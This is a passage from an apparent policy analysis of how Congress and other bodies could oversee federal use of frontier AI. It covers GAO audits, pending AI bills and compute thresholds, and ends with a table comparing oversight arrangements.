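The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves a single 15-year term. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so the GAO can't order an agency to stop using an AI system. But Chief Justice Roberts wrote in a 2026 ruling that Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own functions.

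In a 2021 report on facial recognition, GAO auditors found that 14 federal agencies had used systems owned by outsiders, such as companies or state police, to support criminal investigations. Thirteen of them didn't know which outside systems their employees were using. Officials at one agency told the auditors that its employees didn't use such systems, then polled the employees and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. The agencies had failed to keep track of these uses, which no statute exempted from scrutiny.

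The GAO already uses cleared staff to audit classified weapons programmes, and often publishes a version of its findings without the sensitive details. Security agencies could object that every additional reader of a secret file might leak it, but these audits already accept that risk. The GAO has weaker access to intelligence work, because it can sue most agencies for records but not for those that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence material. Congress would have to change this before the GAO could reliably audit the NSA's use of frontier models.

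An audit can also take a year, and the agency may have replaced the model by then. Auditors could therefore examine how the agency chooses, tests and monitors its models, since those procedures change more slowly. A party that controls both Congress and the presidency might still ignore the results, but the other party and the press could use them.

### The bills before Congress

Several bills would give oversight of frontier AI a firmer basis than a presidential order. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 includes security testing, independent audits and transparency duties for frontier systems, according to De Mooy. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to alert congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. That would make it harder for the executive branch to withhold a supplier's failure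 from Congress.

An older bill, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department has strong scientists and experience with classified work. It also builds nuclear weapons and uses AI in its own laboratories, so the bill would make it both tester and user.

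The Great American AI Act identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. De Mooy warns that developers can keep a training run below such a threshold, that better algorithms produce the same abilities with less computing power, and that further training can add new skills without crossing the threshold. She would keep computing power as a first screen, because developers can calculate it in advance, but would add tests of dangerous abilities and let officials update the criteria.

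The main proposal on military AI is the Senate committee's defense bill, which would write rules on autonomous weapons into law. Commanders could fairly object that Congress can't revise a statute as fast as weapons change, and that a rigid rule could put American troops at a disadvantage. Congress could answer much of this objection by allowing temporary waivers that the Pentagon must report, as it already must report waivers under its own directive.

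None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce them again.

### The arrangements compared

The entries for proposals assume that lawmakers adopt them roughly as their supporters describe them.

| Arrangement | See secret material? | Publish? | Stop a use? | Survive the government's displeasure? |
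|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK judicial commissioners | yes | yes, with cuts for security | yes, by refusing a warrant | mostly |
| US privacy board | yes | yes, but only staff reports without a quorum | no | no |
| US inspectors general | mostly | yes | no | no |
| European Data Protection Supervisor, for Europol | yes | yes | yes | he kept his post, but lawmakers changed the law after his order |
| UK AISI | some | yes, but no duty to | no | weak, since ministers can reorganise it |
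| Exemptions that expire | yes, if the overseer has clearance | a list of most exemptions | yes, by refusing renewal | depends on who grants them |
| Tillipman's testing standard | through the NSA's annex | the method, but not the test questions | no | only with a basis in statute |
| GAO audits | mostly, but weaker for intelligence | yes | no | strong |
| Great American AI Act | depends on the final text | yes | depends on the final text | the rules would last until Congress changed them |
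| Statutory rules on autonomous weapons | through congressional committees | the rules, but perhaps not the waivers | yes, by making it unlawful | the rules would last until Congress changed them |
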